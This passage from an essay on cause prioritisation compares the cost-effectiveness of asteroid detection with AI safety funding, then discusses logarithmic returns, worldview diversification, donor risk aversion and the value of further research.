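If we count only people alive today, the risk of extinction alone doesn't justify the asteroid search, because even the lower cost per life is well above the $10 million or so that American agencies would pay to save a life. The search easily passes that test when we include smaller objects, one to ten kilometres wide, which are about 300 times more likely to hit the Earth. NASA once estimated that one of these could kill a quarter of humanity. So the asteroid programme isn't a good precedent for spending money only to reduce a tiny chance of extinction, unless future people count for a great deal.

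Asteroid detection is a good example of diminishing returns. After the surveys, the estimated chance of an impact by a one-to-ten-kilometre asteroid this century fell from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 120,000. Newberry calculates that finding the remaining asteroids for $1.2 billion would cost $75,000 per life saved. This assumes that finding them would remove the whole risk. If warning still gives people only a 1 in 20 chance of preventing the harm, the cost is about $1.5 million per life saved, nearly 50 times that of the earlier surveys.

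Astronomers have since turned to smaller asteroids. *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection*, from the Darden School of Business, describes a model by the decision analyst Asa Palley and four colleagues. They found that asteroids up to 140 metres wide pose a greater combined threat than those over 500 metres, partly because astronomers have already found almost all of the large ones. In their model, a $700 million telescope in Chile is worth building if a life is valued at more than $1.18 million. Adding NEO Surveyor, an $800 million space telescope, is worthwhile only if a life is valued at more than $3 million. Both telescopes are worthwhile at the values normally placed on a life in the United States, but the best global health charities save lives for far less money.

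Spending has grown as the cheap opportunities have run out. The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* reports that asteroid surveys received less than $4 million a year in the late 2000s. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) lists $296.7 million for planetary defence in 2024 and a request for $304.2 million in 2026, most of it for the NEO Surveyor telescope. Congress then gave the telescope $300 million for 2026, slightly more than NASA had requested for it, according to Kiraly's *You just saved NASA's budget* (2026). In May 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives proposed another $283.7 million for 2027, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). NASA plans to cut planetary defence to about $80 million a year from 2028.

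### What the current division of money assumes

No single funder divides the world's spending between asteroids and AI, but we can use the logarithmic rule to work out what would have to be true for the current division to be right.

Charitable spending on AI safety in 2026 is about six times NASA's planetary defence budget. Newberry's figures imply about 16,000 expected deaths this century from the remaining large asteroids. Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid Detection* cites an older NASA estimate of about 150 expected deaths a year from asteroids, which gives almost the same total. The median superforecaster's 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 implies 30 million expected deaths, about 1,900 times the asteroid total.

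With logarithmic returns, a ratio of six to one is right only if doubling asteroid spending removes about 300 times as large a share of asteroid risk as doubling AI safety spending removes of AI risk. Since asteroid spending can't remove more than 100% of the asteroid risk, the ratio is right only if doubling AI safety spending removes less than about a third of 1% of the AI risk. Greaves and MacAskill thought $1 billion would remove at least 1%. On these figures, AI safety should get a larger share than it does, even if we accept a forecast far below most AI researchers' estimates.

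If the chance of extinction from AI were one in a million, the answer would probably be different. AI would then account for 8,000 expected deaths, half as many as asteroids. Spending six times as much on AI as on asteroids would make sense only if doubling AI spending removed 12 times as large a share of AI risk as doubling asteroid spending removed of asteroid risk.

### How funders divide their money

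Coefficient Giving puts substantial resources behind each of several worldviews that it finds plausible, rather than putting all its money into whichever cause has the highest expected value. Karnofsky, its co-founder, called this approach "worldview diversification". One worldview gives most weight to people alive today, another also gives considerable weight to animals, and a third gives most weight to the long-term future.

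Dividing the budget between worldviews first departs from the equal-marginal rule. Suppose a funder is 10% confident that 10^14 future people count as much as anyone else, and 90% confident that only the eight billion people alive today count. Averaging the two views makes preventing extinction about 1,250 times as valuable as an otherwise equal project that helps only people alive today. Under the logarithmic rule, the project for people alive today would get less than 0.1% of the budget. A funder who divides the money between worldviews first might give that project 90%.

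Dividing the money this way protects a funder from staking everything on one set of moral assumptions, but supporters of either worldview could point to a different division that they think would do far more good. The equal-marginal rule still applies within each part of the budget, where projects are easier to compare.

A donor's attitude to risk can also change the ranking. In 2023, researchers at Rethink Priorities compared several kinds of risk aversion and found that campaigns for cage-free hens remained cost-effective under nearly all of them. The case for reducing existential risk depended much more on which kind a donor has.

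The same degree of caution can make a project look about twice as valuable or only a thousandth as valuable, depending on what the donor is cautious about. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9%, and a cautious donor squares the probability of a good outcome before multiplying it by its value. If the donor is cautious about how the world turns out, the project raises the squared chance of survival from 0.9801 to 0.9821, a gain of about 0.002, which is twice the gain without squaring. If the donor is cautious about whether the donation makes a difference, the relevant probability is 0.1%, and its square is one in a million, a thousandth of the unsquared probability.

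The second kind of caution is hard to defend for someone who mainly cares about other people, because those at risk have no reason to mind which donor gets the credit for saving them. This caution is more understandable in someone who wants to avoid wasting their career.

Some critics object to funding work on existential risk because they think it draws money and attention away from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy. Some of them also claim that talk of existential risk caused the boom in AI investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence for this, and adds that greater investment could pay for work on both kinds of harm. This is a good reply to the claim that one concern must crowd out the other across society. But a foundation with a fixed budget still has to choose, and the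 equal-marginal rule applies to present harms as well as future ones.

### Paying to find out more

Funders can also spend part of a budget on learning how to divide the rest. The asteroid surveys couldn't stop an impact themselves, but if they had found an asteroid on a collision course, governments would have known to spend heavily on stopping it.

Information is valuable only if it might change a decision. Suppose there are two approaches to making AI safe, exactly one of which works, and a donor has no idea which. Without further research, the best choice is to spend half the budget on each, so half the money is wasted. The donor should be willing to pay up to half the budget to learn which one works, since spending the other half on that approach would do as much good as splitting the whole budget.

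Research rarely gives a certain answer. A study that would identify the right approach 80% of the time is worth up to about 18% of the budget if returns are logarithmic, and up to 37.5% if returns don't diminish. The study is worth less when returns diminish because a donor who supports both approaches is already partly protected against choosing the wrong one.

The same method can suggest which questions deserve research. Suppose AI safety has an expected weight of 7.5 and all other causes have a combined weight of 10.

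| What the donor doesn't know | Possible weights for AI safety (equally likely) | Most it is worth paying to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the risk is 5% or 10% | 5 or 10 | 1.4% of the budget |
| Whether safety work is effective | 0.1 or 14.9 | 17% of the budget |

These figures are invented, but real estimates of what AI safety spending achieves differ by a factor of thousands, while many specialists' estimates of the risk lie between 1% and 50%. Another survey about p(doom) may therefore be worth much less to a funder than a good test of whether earlier grants worked. Martin and Pindyck similarly suggest running their model with a range of values for each uncertain quantity to see which quantities change the decision, then concentrating research on those.

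Greaves and MacAskill argue that the option of doing research strengthens the case for longtermism, as long as later donors act on the results. They also suggest that a society could save money in a fund and spend it when a good opportunity appears. The savings would earn interest, though a future government might misuse them.

Studying a risk further and saving money for later both work better when a catastrophe is unlikely to happen soon. Astronomers could spend decades cataloguing asteroids because a large impact in any given decade was very unlikely. If AI could cause a catastrophe within ten years, as Hubinger fears, a fifteen-year study would finish too late, and money saved for 2050 would also come too late. Funders who take such short timelines seriously should favour research that gives an answer within a year or two, and pay for the most promising safety work while they wait for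 the results.
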